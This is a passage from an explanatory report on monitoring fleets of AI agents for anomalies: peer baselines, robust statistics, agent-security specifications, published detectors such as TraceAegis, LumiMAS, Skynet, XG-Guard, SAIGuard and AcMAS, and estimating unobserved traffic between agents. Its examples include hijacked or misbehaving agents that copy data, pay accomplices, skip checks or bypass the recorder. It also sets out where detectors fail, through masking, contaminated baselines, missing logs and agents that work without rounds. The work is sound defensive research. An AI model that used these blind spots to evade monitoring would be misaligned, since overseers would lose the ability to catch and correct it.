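The norm is therefore the peers' behaviour this week. The method uses the target's past only to choose the peers, so it doesn't need a model of how the target usually behaves.

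The distance in the last step is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here *y* is the target's list of numbers, *μ* is the peers' mean, and *C* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the expression gives a single number. With only one feature, D is the absolute value of the z-score.

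The advantage of the Mahalanobis distance is that it picks up unusual combinations. Suppose that agents handling complaints look up more records in longer conversations, with a correlation of 0.8. An agent that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both lookups and conversation length has a distance of 1.6, because long conversations need more lookups. An agent that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on lookups and 1.5 below on length has a distance of 4.7, although neither figure is remarkable alone. A company would expect to see many lookups in short conversations if somebody were using the agent to copy data.

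### Results on card accounts

Weston and colleagues tested the method on four months of real data from about 4,000 accounts. Each account had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months, and the researchers used those months to build the peer groups. Fraud affected 6% of the accounts in the fourth month. They ran the detector once a day and measured the share of defrauded accounts it missed for a given number of flags.

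The researchers compared the method with a detector that used every other account as the peer group, to check whether the method was only finding accounts that would look strange in any group. They concluded that some accounts track each other closely enough to reveal fraud, including fraud that doesn't stand out from the whole population. Their presentation plots the results as curves and doesn't give a detection rate. The plot of the difference between the two detectors covers only ten percentage points either way, which suggests that the gain was modest.

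The conditions were also favourable, because every account was busy and had a clean history. Weston and colleagues measure the quality of a group by the average squared distance between the target and its peers over time. A low value means the peers track the target well. They use this measure to identify the accounts on which the method is most likely to work.

*Fault mining using peer group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2012) proposes the same idea for finding faults in large collections of devices, and demonstrates it on privately run weather stations across the UK. Weston and colleagues point out that a device's behaviour can be typical of the whole population and still be far from that of its peers. For example, a thermometer on a Scottish hilltop that starts to report the average British temperature is probably broken. Similarly, an agent that normally needs 30 lookups for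 its difficult cases and drops to 12 might have stopped checking them properly, but it would look average in a comparison with all complaints agents.

### Does similarity help when the agents are copies?

In a fleet of agents, peer group analysis would clear both Agent 61 and Agent 140. The peers of Agent 61 would be other agents that have long made about 30 lookups, and the peers of Agent 140 would have received the same update. This should reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss misbehaviour that began before the records did or that the peers share. The problem did not arise in the card test because the researchers had selected accounts without fraud in the learning period. A company that has just started monitoring its agents can't make that selection.

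Copies of one agent also have fewer lasting differences for the method to use. If two complaints agents had similar figures last month because they happened to receive similar complaints, there is no reason to expect the resemblance to last. To test this with the group-quality measure, the company would choose the peers using January's data and check whether they track the target better in February than 100 complaints agents picked at random. If they don't, a group fixed by role is simpler and just as good.

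An alternative that needs less computation is to track the gap between each agent and its group over time. Agent 61 normally makes 18 more lookups than the group median, and today it makes 22 more. Agent 140's gap was zero before the update and is still zero. This method combines the two norms without searching for similar agents, but it misses the same cases as peer group analysis and should not replace the separate scores.

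Weston and colleagues do not test a credit card account on days when it makes no transactions, so a long silence never raises an alarm. That is reasonable for credit cards, but it would be a mistake when monitoring agents, because an agent that falls silent may have found a way around the recorder.

### Group size and mixed roles

A small group gives an unreliable baseline. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a MAD computed from ten agents is typically wrong by more than a third, and one computed from 200 agents by about 8%. Ten complaints agents might easily produce a MAD of 2 or 4 when the true value is 3. Even with the correct median, Agent 61 would then score 7.4 or 3.7, which could determine whether it triggers an urgent alert or no alert.

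A large group is more likely to mix agents that do different work. Suppose that half the complaints agents handle lost parcels, which typically take 6 lookups (MAD 2), and the other half handle billing disputes, which typically take 24 (MAD 3). For all 200 together, the median is about 13, which is typical of neither half, and the MAD is about 9. If a lost-parcels agent starts making 30 lookups, its score is 1.3 against the mixed group but 8.1 against the other lost-parcels agents.

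If only 20 of the 200 agents handle billing disputes, the opposite error occurs. The median and MAD then describe the lost-parcels agents well, but an ordinary billing agent scores about 5 every day. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that applying generic thresholds to different types of agent can cause both errors. It recommends choosing separate measurements as well as separate baselines for each type. A company might track how many emails a customer-support agent sends and how often it retrieves records across customers, and which commands a coding agent runs.

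Splitting the group solves the problem of mixed roles but makes the groups smaller. If the company divides its 200 complaints agents by four product lines, two languages and two model versions, it has 16 groups of 12 or 13 agents, and the estimates are nearly as poor as with ten. It should therefore split only on differences that change the measurement in question. If language affects the length of a conversation but not the number of payments, for example, the company can split by language when it measures length and combine the languages when it measures payments. Weston and colleagues also describe a way to choose the group size automatically for each account.

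### When a minority of the group is already misbehaving

Misbehaving members of the comparison group cause two kinds of error. In *masking*, they widen the apparent range of normal behaviour, so they no longer look extreme. In *swamping*, they pull the baseline towards themselves, so a normal member looks strange.

Medians resist both because they depend on the order of the values, not their size. If one of the 200 complaints agents makes 3,400 lookups per run instead of 12, the mean rises by about 17 while the median hardly changes. If 20 agents already make 34 lookups, increasing theirs to 3,400 doesn't change the median. Bad agents could move the median to any value they liked only if they made up at least half of the group.

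But a minority of bad agents still weakens the detector. The table shows each bad agent's score when the monitor computes the baseline from the whole group. It assumes that the lookup counts of honest agents handling complaints follow a bell curve with a median of 12 and a MAD of 3, and that every bad agent makes 34 lookups.

| Bad agents out of 200 | Robust z (median and MAD) | Ordinary z (mean and standard deviation) |
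|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With one bad agent, it barely matters whether the detector uses means or medians. With 20, a detector with a threshold of 3 catches all of them if it uses medians and none if it uses means. With 50, it misses them either way, although three-quarters of the group is still honest. The median still describes normal behaviour fairly well, having risen only to about 14, but the MAD has grown by more than half. Detecting many group members that misbehave together requires other methods.

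Weston and colleagues deal with contamination by leaving an account out of other accounts' baselines on any day when it is far from its own peers. In practice, they keep the 75% of each group who are closest to their own peers. This works with the Mahalanobis distance, whose mean and covariance are not in themselves robust to bad members. However, the rule discards a quarter of the group even when every member is honest. Because the remaining members are more alike than the full group, distances come out larger, and the company would need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

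An agent's own history can be contaminated too. If an agent misbehaved on five of the past 30 days, the median of its history still describes its normal days fairly well. If it misbehaved on 20 of them, the median describes the misbehaviour, and a return to good conduct looks anomalous.

### What current specifications ask for

The most detailed published specification is Sharif's Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and is not itself a standard. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

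AEBA uses both kinds of norm. Its baselines can cover one agent or a peer group, and it requires one for the past 24 hours or so and another for about 90 days. Sharif lists what a minimal baseline should contain:

- the rate of events per minute
- the mix of event types
- the number of different tools the agent uses in a given time
- the cost of each task
- how concentrated payments are among recipients
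- the groups to which the agent belongs
- its usual hours of operation, where relevant

Groups in AEBA are fixed lists of members. An authority that the company trusts signs each list, its purpose and the dates it is valid, so an agent cannot choose its own group. The specification sets no minimum group size and includes no test of whether the members behave alike.

Each event gets a deviation score between 0 and 1 that combines the event rate, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and agreement with the peer baseline. The implementer chooses the weights, so a product could comply while giving the peer baseline almost no influence. In Sharif's worked example, a hidden instruction makes a shopping agent send repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient, and detection relies entirely on departures from that agent's own past behaviour.

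Contamination could distort this score, because 1 stands for the largest deviation observed while the baseline was forming. A single extreme incident in those weeks would make every later deviation look small by comparison. The baseline record includes the median event rate, but its measures of spread are the standard deviation and two high percentiles, not the MAD.

AWS's guidance compares each agent with its own past behaviour. Suggested metrics include how often an agent picks each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it passes a case to a human. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* adds baselines for multi-agent workflows, such as the rate of messages and the errors between each pair of agents. Those agents work together and may have quite different jobs, so these baselines do not compare similar agents.

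Google Cloud offers an anomaly detection service for agents built with its own development kit. According to its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and lightweight machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer reasons about the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. The overview does not specify whether a session is unusual compared with the agent's own past, with other agents or with a general model. A customer would need to know this to interpret an alert, because Agent 61 would be an outlier under one of these comparisons and normal under another.

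| Specification or service | Agent's own past | Group of similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| AEBA (Sharif) | Yes | Yes, from a signed list |
| AWS guidance | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud's service | Not specified | Not specified |

A company that followed only the AWS guidance could probably explain Agent 140, because the guidance recommends matching anomalies with updates to the model or configuration, but it would have no reason to look at Agent 61. Adding the group comparison would take little extra data, since the company could compute a daily median for each role from the metrics it already collects.

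## Turning an agent's activity into an anomaly score

A robust z-score measures how unusual a single number is, such as the number of records an agent looks up per run. Some misbehaviour leaves all these numbers unchanged. A refund agent that pays first and checks the order afterwards makes the usual number of tool calls, and one that invents a reason for a payment may write a report of the usual length. To detect these cases, a score must use the sequence of actions, the agent's text, or the model's internal state, and each requires a different kind of access to the agent.

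### Tool-call paths and the conditions on them

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a detector that learns which sequences of tool calls an agent normally makes and what conditions lead to them. It needs the order of the calls and each call's input and output, all of which a gateway can log, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning.

Their example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up keywords for the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then calls the tools of the relevant departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call them in either order. A detector that compared whole sequences could treat the less common order as a new pattern. TraceAegis avoids this as follows:

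1. Give every tool a level according to where it appears in past normal runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
2. Split each run into short paths with one tool from each level. The run above becomes "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics" and "keywords, analysis, psychiatry".
3. For each path, collect the inputs that led to the final call, and have a language model summarise them in a rule. For example, pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics.
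4. Split each new run in the same way. Flag it if it contains an unfamiliar path, or a familiar path whose rule it breaks.

The result is a yes or a no, so an operator who gets too many false alarms has no threshold to raise.

In the invented fleet, the normal path for a refund might be "check identity, find order, pay", and a rule might require the payment to go to the customer who placed the order. An agent that skipped the identity check would produce an unfamiliar path, while the agent that pays an accomplice who bought nothing would break the payment rule.

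Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from the hospital agent, and the same number of each from an agent that files purchase requests for a carmaker. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new and malicious sequence of calls. The other half followed a familiar sequence in which something did not fit, such as a patient with foot pain going to the ear, nose and throat department.

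With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal hospital runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The same model without the learned paths and rules caught 77.7% and 75.7%. In the hospital test, the gain was largest for familiar sequences, where TraceAegis caught 148 of 150 abnormal runs and the model alone caught 113.

The published precision and accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 3.3% for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. At 3.3%, the invented company would get 330 false alarms a day from its refund agents alone. With Gemma 3 27B, a cheaper language model, the implied rate in the hospital test is 36%.

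Liu and colleagues also used TraceAegis at a technology company whose own security testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, hidden content in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 attacks that changed the order of the agent's steps. That figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

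The norm comes from past runs of the same kind of agent, so the 200 refund agents could pool their runs. TraceAegis trains only on normal runs, so someone has to check that they are normal. By design, new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them, so if one hijacked run gets into the training data, the path it took could count as normal from then on. A reviewer can at least read the learned paths and rules and look for ones that should not be there, which they could not do with the neural networks that most other methods use.

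### Measurements and text together

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, score the whole run of a team of agents with *autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original. If it has trained only on normal runs, it should rebuild normal runs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared error:

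score = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* numbers that describe the run, and *x̂*ᵢ is the rebuilt version.

LumiMAS has three of these networks. The first takes measurements of each agent's work, such as running time, tokens used and number of tool calls. The second takes the text the agents' models produce, with each output converted into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The third, the combined detector, takes the compressed versions from the first two and tries to rebuild them.

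The norm comes from past runs of the same team. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested the detector on 200 runs, half of them with a failure. They trained the autoencoders only on normal runs but used labelled failures to choose the threshold. A company that has never seen a failure could not choose the threshold this way and would probably get somewhat worse results.

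Each cell in the table gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Failure | Measurements | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 64%, 13% | 63%, 20% | 65%, 12% |
| Bias | 63%, 46% | 67%, 44% | 65%, 33% |
| Attack in the user's request | 83%, 40% | 87%, 23% | 84%, 24% |
| Attack in a web page | 97%, 9% | 91%, 9% | 94%, 6% |
| Poisoned memory | 80%, 75% | 71%, 28% | 61%, 65% |

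The measurements column is the most useful for partial observability because it shows how well the detector works when the monitor cannot read any text. With measurements alone, the detector did very well on the web-page attack, but that attack led agents to follow one deceptive link after another, which uses a lot of time and tokens. A page that caused a refund agent to make a single £400 payment would hardly affect either.

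Poisoned memory changes the information agents act on, but not how much work they do, so the workload measurements were nearly useless for detecting it. Adding them to the text made the detector perform worse than it did with text alone. A company should therefore test each data source separately before combining them.

Averaged over all the tests, the combined detector had a recall of 76.8% and a false-positive rate of 26.7%, which is far too high for most uses. LumiMAS therefore has a classifying stage, in which a language model reads the log of each flagged run and labels it as a type of failure or as "benign". A benign label cancels the alarm. Solomon and colleagues report that this stage cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. If the reduction applied evenly, about 11% of normal runs would still set off an alarm, or 1,100 refund runs a day in the invented fleet.

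A classifier that can cancel alarms can also cancel correct ones. The reviewing model in Canale's simulated company cancelled the alarms for at least 31% of real attacks, so recall needs to be measured again after this stage. The classifier in LumiMAS also tended to mislabel attacks as hallucinations. This mistake doesn't cancel the alarm, but it leads the investigator to look first for a fault in the model rather than an attacker.

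The detector takes 0.057 seconds per run and uses no tokens, while the fastest alternative that used a language model took 8.4 seconds. Training takes about an hour on an ordinary processor and must be repeated when one of the agents' tools is replaced. However, a language model that read the logs was much better at finding bias, with a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 11%. Biased answers take no longer to write than unbiased ones, and Solomon and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the model's own training data, so the logs look similar either way.

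### Whole workflows

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph. Each step is a point, labelled with the role of the agent that took it, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Arrows show which step came first, who delegated work to whom and which results a later step used. One neural network encodes the labels and another encodes the shape of the graph, including how far each step is from the start and how much later work depends on it.

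To build the graph, the monitor needs a record of every step, every hand-off between agents, and which result went into which step. It may not need to keep the full text, because the networks use categories as labels.

Skynet trains only on normal workflows and makes its own examples of what abnormal ones might look like. It breaks one regularity of a normal workflow at a time, for instance by giving an action to an agent with the wrong role, drawing data from an unexpected source, removing a hand-off or lengthening a series of retries. It also makes harmless variants, such as one that swaps two steps that do not depend on each other. Its networks learn to place the harmless variants close to the original workflow and the broken ones far away.

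After training, Skynet sorts the normal workflows into 150 clusters. The score of a new workflow *G* is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

S(*G*) = minₖ ‖z(*G*) − cₖ‖²

Here z(*G*) is the vector that the two networks produce for the workflow, and cₖ is the centre of cluster *k*. Having many centres allows for mixed roles. If complaints agents handle both lost parcels and billing disputes, the two kinds of work can form separate clusters, and a run only has to resemble one of them. When the researchers replaced the 150 centres with one, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6%.

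The threshold depends only on the scores of normal workflows. With this threshold, Skynet flagged five of 562 normal workflows it had not trained on, a false-positive rate of 0.89%. Recall was 89.4% over 808 abnormal runs from three public collections, with 100% on two of them and 82.7% on ATBench, which covers a wider range of risks. Within ATBench, Skynet caught all 25 cases in which an agent executed a malicious tool, but only 74% of the attacks hidden in material the agent read.

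These figures probably overstate Skynet's performance, because the normal runs were household, science and shopping tasks from a single dataset, while the abnormal runs came from other collections. A detector could therefore do well by recognising which collection a run came from. Skynet caught every example of all 17 types of failure in one collection, including agents that had merely misjudged their own progress, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise the collection. A better test would include normal runs from the collections that supplied the abnormal ones.

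Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that removing the network that encodes the graph's shape lowers recall by four percentage points. But they measured this in a separate run, where the full system's recall was five points higher than in the main results on the same data. The four-point drop is smaller than that difference between runs, so it is weak evidence that the network helps.

In the paper's comparison, TraceAegis caught about 95% of abnormal runs in the two narrower collections but only 34.6% in ATBench. Despite the mismatch in the data, this suggests that learned paths suit an agent with a stable routine, such as issuing refunds, better than a general assistant whose tasks vary.

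Skynet takes 0.08 seconds on average to score a run, so the invented company's 50,000 runs would need a little over an hour of computing a day. It can also score a run again after each step, which takes about a tenth of a second at step 20, so it could raise an alarm before the run ends. However, its published recall was measured on complete runs.

### Scoring each agent against those it exchanges messages with

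If five agents work together on a complaint and the run looks abnormal, an investigator still has to find out which agent is responsible. Graph anomaly detectors score each agent separately, but they compare it with the other participants in the conversation, who may have different jobs, rather than with the 199 other agents in the same role.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such a detector, XG-Guard. It is "bi-level" because it scores both whole responses and individual tokens, since an attack may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise harmless response. It works as follows:

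1. Draw a graph with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's messages go to another.
2. Convert each agent's response into a vector, and do the same for every token in it.
3. Use a neural network to mix in information from the agents whose messages it receives, then add the agent's own vector back so that an odd response does not blend into its surroundings.
4. Average the results over all the agents. This average represents the theme of the conversation.
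5. Measure how far each agent lies from the theme, once for the whole response and once for its tokens.

The final score combines the two distances, after rescaling both to the same range:

s = s_response + Cov(s_response, s_token) × s_token

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two distances tend to rank the agents in the same order and negative when they tend to rank them in opposite orders. When it is negative, the formula reverses the token scores. Negative covariance can occur when a few strange words pull the token-level theme towards the attacker, making honest agents look like the outliers.

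Without the adjustment, Pan and colleagues' method did no better than guessing on tool attacks. When they simply averaged the two scores, AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent scores higher than a randomly chosen good one) fell from about 99% to 48%.

XG-Guard trains on conversations without attacks, learning to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than another's. Its AUC ranged from 87% to nearly 100% across six sets of attacks and four arrangements of agents. Two of the 24 results were below 90%, although the paper's text claims more than 90% throughout. G-Safeguard, an older graph detector that trains on labelled attacks, scored between 95% and 100%. The labels helped most with manipulated instructions and hardly at all with attacks through tools.

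In the tests of whether XG-Guard could stop attacks, the three agents with the highest scores counted as attackers. A company would need a score threshold instead, because most of its conversations would contain no attacker and the top-three rule would flag three innocent agents in each of them.

The method also assumes that most participants are honest and have broadly similar things to say. If a separate message plants a false claim and four of the five agents handling a complaint believe it, the agent that objects is furthest from the theme. An agent that joins only to check the legal position could look just as odd. Pan and colleagues' token scores offer some help with such cases by highlighting the words that contributed most to an alarm. In one example they highlighted "find the personal details", but they sometimes highlight punctuation.

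### Scoring a message before it arrives

A detector that waits for an agent's response may be too late. Removing an agent from the conversation does not recover a customer list it has already emailed to a stranger. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each message before the recipient acts on it.

SAIGuard keeps a graph of a team of agents, in which each agent has a vector that encodes its role, memory, tools and past interactions. It adds an incoming message to the recipient's vector and uses a neural network to estimate how the message's effect would spread. Each layer represents one round of messages, and the agents' own models do not run. A decoder trained on normal runs then attempts to reconstruct the state of each agent and of the whole team.

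SAIGuard flags the message if any of these errors is more than three robust standard deviations above its normal median. It blocks bad messages from outside, and if someone has tampered with a message between agents, it has the sender rewrite it. The method compares messages with the team's own past behaviour and needs no labelled attacks, but the monitor must be able to read and delay every message.

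The case for scoring the whole team rests on a trial with six agents, in which a tool attack on one agent changed no agent's state by more than 3% but changed the team's combined state by 52%. Part of that contrast may be an artefact, because each percentage is relative to the size of the state itself. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when combined, so the combined state can be small enough that a small change is a large share of it.

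Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with six other detectors in teams of eight agents, with three attacks per test. The results are averages over four types of attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| Dominant | 30.7% | 68.0% |
| TAM | 27.3% | 70.4% |
| PREM | 26.5% | 70.1% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
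| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

The table compares complete defences, not the accuracy of their scores. The other six defences cut an agent off after it has responded, while SAIGuard acts earlier and keeps the agent working. SAIGuard's advantage could come from this timing even if its score were no better.

SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard also depends on the type of attack. Against poisoned memory, 3.4% of attacks succeeded with SAIGuard and 39.0% with XG-Guard. Against injected instructions, the rates were nearly the same, at 8.5% and 9.1%.

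Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard alone detected the memory attacks with 98.4% precision and 99.0% recall. Without the simulated spread of messages, precision was still 95.2% and recall 96.7%, so a simpler version would find most of the same attacks. The simpler version may be worth considering if speed matters, since SAIGuard holds every message until it has scored it.

### Reading the model's internal state

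An attacker can write a malicious message that looks like any other. AcMAS, the July 2026 system that Xu, Tan and colleagues describe in *When Agents Go Rogue*, therefore ignores the messages and uses *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It takes the final layer's activations at the last token of each response, which form one long vector, *h*.

To learn what is normal, AcMAS scales the vectors from known normal runs to the same length and averages them into a prototype, *μ*. The score of a new response is:

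δ = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers flagged any response with a score above 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. They chose this threshold on a validation set to balance false alarms against missed attacks, so this method also needs some labelled attacks to set its threshold, though not to build its prototype.

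The prototype is built from normal runs of agents that share a model, whatever their role. One prototype could therefore serve all 1,000 agents in the invented fleet if they ran on the same model, and there would be a norm to compare a new agent with from its first response. Fifty normal runs were enough to reach nearly the full accuracy. When the agents moved to a new subject area, accuracy fell and stayed lower until the prototype included some normal runs from that area.

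In five tests with hidden instructions, misleading tool results and poisoned memories, AcMAS had a recall of 92% to 95% and a false-positive rate of 4% to 7%. The attackers' instructions imitated the format and style of ordinary requests. Reading the activations and computing the distance added about 3 milliseconds per response, or 0.22% of the time the model took to write it.

The same tests revealed a weakness in graph detectors. Many of these detectors assume that agents exchange messages in rounds, with everyone taking a turn. In real systems, agents often act whenever they have work to do. Xu and colleagues tested both arrangements:

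| Detector | F1, in rounds | F1, without rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 |

Without rounds, G-Safeguard flagged 45% to 50% of normal cases. The comparison did not include XG-Guard and SAIGuard, which also use a graph of which agents communicate with each other. A company whose agents work independently should therefore test both under those conditions before relying on them.

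The main limitation of AcMAS is that it works only if the company runs the model itself or the provider supplies activations, which would rule out most models that companies rent over the internet. It is also somewhat unclear what the score measures, because the final activations summarise everything the agent has read as well as what it is about to do. An agent that reads a malicious instruction and ignores it might therefore score as high as one that obeys. That score would be a useful warning about the input, but a false positive for misbehaviour.

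### What fails first when records are missing

The main experiments in these six papers do not remove records at random, so we must largely infer the order in which the methods would fail. The effect of missing records depends heavily on whether they were already missing during training. If the gateway has never logged a certain tool, TraceAegis learns paths without it, and the only harm is that misuse of the tool goes unnoticed. A gap that begins later is worse because it looks like a change in the agent's behaviour.

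Path and workflow methods would probably fail first. Suppose the invented company's gateway starts to lose 2% of tool calls at random. With six calls per refund run, about 11% of runs would have a gap, or 1,140 a day. TraceAegis would flag each of these unless the remaining calls matched a familiar path. Skynet is likely to have the same trouble, since missing hand-offs are one of the faults it trains on. It also trains on incomplete workflows, so it should tolerate unfinished runs better.

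Missing agents would harm graph detectors more than the occasional missing message would. If a monitor sees four agents at random from a team of eight that includes three bad ones, at least two of the four will be bad half the time. The "theme" then describes the attackers as much as the honest agents, who may not stand out as the majority.

Counts are least affected by missing records. Losing 2% of calls lowers an average of six to about 5.9, which barely changes a z-score. When text is missing, some attacks can still be detected. Using measurements alone, LumiMAS still caught the web-page attack but could not reliably detect poisoned memory. Activation scores do not depend on other agents' records, so gaps in those records do not affect them, but an agent whose activations are unavailable gets no score.

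Checking the log's sequence numbers before computing a score is a sensible precaution. A run with a missing record can then go to a separate queue, where someone finds out whether the recorder failed or the agent bypassed it.

The table starts with the lowest level of access. The entry for encrypted traffic is an inference, because none of the six methods works from traffic alone.

| What the monitor can see | Method | Training data | Source of the norm |
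|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic | Robust z-scores on volume and timing | Normal activity | The same agent or similar agents |
| Running time, tokens and number of calls | Robust z-scores, or LumiMAS with measurements only | Normal runs; LumiMAS also needs labelled failures for its threshold | Similar agents, or the same team's past |
| Tool calls with inputs and outputs | TraceAegis | Normal runs | Past runs of the same kind of agent |
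| Measurements and the text of agents' outputs | LumiMAS, combined | Normal runs, with labelled failures for the threshold | The same team's past |
| Every step, hand-off and flow of data | Skynet | Normal workflows | Past workflows of many kinds |
| The text of all messages between agents | XG-Guard | Normal conversations | Other agents in the conversation |
| All messages, before delivery, and agents' roles and memories | SAIGuard | Normal runs | The same team's past |
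| The model's activations | AcMAS | Normal runs, with labelled attacks for the threshold | Agents that use the same model |

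## Estimating communication that was not observed

A monitor can sometimes count the messages each agent sends and receives without knowing who is at the other end. This happens, for example, when agents communicate through a shared relay over encrypted connections, because only the relay's records show where the messages go.

Graph detectors can't use such totals directly. SAIGuard and the graph detectors that Shi and colleagues compared it with need the links between agents as input. So does *SentinelAgent* (2025), which models agents' interactions as a graph and searches it for anomalies. A company with only totals would first have to estimate the links.

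### Three agents with the same totals

Suppose agents A, B and C exchange messages for an hour in one of two patterns:

| Link | Everyone writes to everyone | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 20 |
| A to C | 10 | 0 |
| B to A | 10 | 0 |
| B to C | 10 | 20 |
| C to A | 10 | 20 |
| C to B | 10 | 0 |

Each agent sends 20 messages and receives 20 in both patterns, so the totals do not distinguish them. If A sends *x* messages to B, it must send 20 − *x* to C. The other totals then require B to send *x* to C and 20 − *x* to A, and C to send *x* to A and 20 − *x* to B. *x* can be any whole number from 0 to 20, so 21 patterns fit the totals.

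Observing any one of the six links directly is therefore enough to tell the two patterns apart. For example, if the monitor also counts 10 messages from A to B, everyone is writing to everyone, and if it counts 20, the agents form a ring.

Larger groups need far more direct observation. *P* agents have *P*(*P* − 1) links and 2*P* totals, one of which is redundant because total messages sent must equal total messages received. In general, the monitor must observe at least *P*² − 3*P* + 1 links to calculate the rest. That is 11 of the 20 links in a team of five, and 39,401 of the 39,800 links among the invented company's refund agents.

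A few observations still help if the company chooses them well. In road-traffic simulations, *Bayesian inference on dynamic linear models of day-to-day origin-destination flows* (2016) found that errors fell as the researchers counted vehicles on more roads. Results were worst when they counted only a road that carried no information about some journeys. The company should start with links between agents that have no reason to communicate, where even one message is worth investigating.

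### What repeated totals add

*Network tomography* estimates the traffic between pairs of points from totals measured elsewhere. According to *Estimating latent processes on a network from indirect measurements* (2012), the statistician Y. Vardi coined the term in 1996, when he extended a method from medical imaging to communication networks. Transport planners face the same problem when they estimate journeys from traffic counts.

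Many patterns fit the same totals, so every method must add an assumption. *Linearly Constrained Generalized Linear Models with Applications in Origin-Destination Estimation* (2026) describes three approaches: choosing the pattern closest to a prior guess, fitting a regression, and modelling how congestion affects drivers' routes. A simple alternative, the gravity model, estimates the traffic on each link by multiplying the sender's total by the recipient's and dividing by all traffic. In the three-agent example, it gives every link the same estimate, which is wrong if the agents form a ring.

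Even when the routes are known, estimates can be rough. *Fast inference of ill-posed problems within a convex space* (2016) reports an average relative error of 30% in estimated traffic between pairs of points on Abilene, an American internet network.

Totals from many hours contain more information than totals from one, because they show which agents' activity rises and falls together. Suppose the count on each link follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean. The only messages that appear both in A's sent total and in B's received total are those from A to B, so if the links are independent:

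Cov(sent by A, received by B) = rate from A to B

Over 100 hours, this covariance would be about 10 ± 2 if every agent writes to every other agent, and about 20 ± 3 in the ring. Lev-Ari, Ephraim and Mark (2020), in *Traffic Rate Network Tomography with Higher-Order Cumulants*, restate Vardi's general condition: the rates are identifiable if every link contributes to at least one total and no two links contribute to exactly the same totals. Sent and received totals meet this condition for any number of agents, although the estimates may need a great many hours of data.

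### How Hou, Yılmaz and Hero fill in the missing traffic

*Anomaly Detection in Partially Observed Traffic Networks* (Hou, Yılmaz and Hero, 2018) starts from the premise that a monitor can detect a change without accurately estimating every link. It compares estimated traffic with a known baseline and tests whether the difference is too large to be estimation error.

The unknown is a *traffic matrix*, a table with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. The entry *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of messages from *i* to *j* in one period, such as an hour. The monitor has three kinds of totals:

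- the messages each agent sent, which are the row sums
- the messages each agent received, which are the column sums
- the messages that passed through intermediate points, such as a relay that serves some of the links but creates and absorbs no messages

It may also observe some links directly. The model assumes that each count follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate Λᵢⱼ. Before any data are observed, it assumes that each rate is probably near its baseline. This assumption, called the *prior*, is expressed as a gamma distribution that peaks at the baseline. The parameter ε controls how narrow the distribution is.

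The method uses *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard procedure for estimation with hidden data. It alternates between filling in the hidden counts and updating the rates:

1. Start with the rates that reproduce the average totals with the smallest overall change from the baseline.
2. Divide each total among its links in proportion to their current rates. This is the expectation step. For the messages that A sent, the estimate for the link to B is: (sent by A) × Λ_AB / (Λ_AB + Λ_AC). Do the same with the messages that B received and with the intermediate totals.
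3. Add up the estimates for each link and update its rate. This is the maximisation step: rate = (ε × baseline + estimated count) / (ε + 3T).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

*T* is the number of periods, and the 3 stands for the three kinds of totals, so the estimated count is a sum of 3*T* estimates. The number ε has the effect of adding ε further estimates that all equal the baseline. Suppose a link has a baseline of 10 messages an hour, and 24 hours of totals all suggest 20. The estimated count is 3 × 24 × 20 = 1,440, and the updated rate depends on ε as follows:

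| ε | Updated rate |
|---|---|
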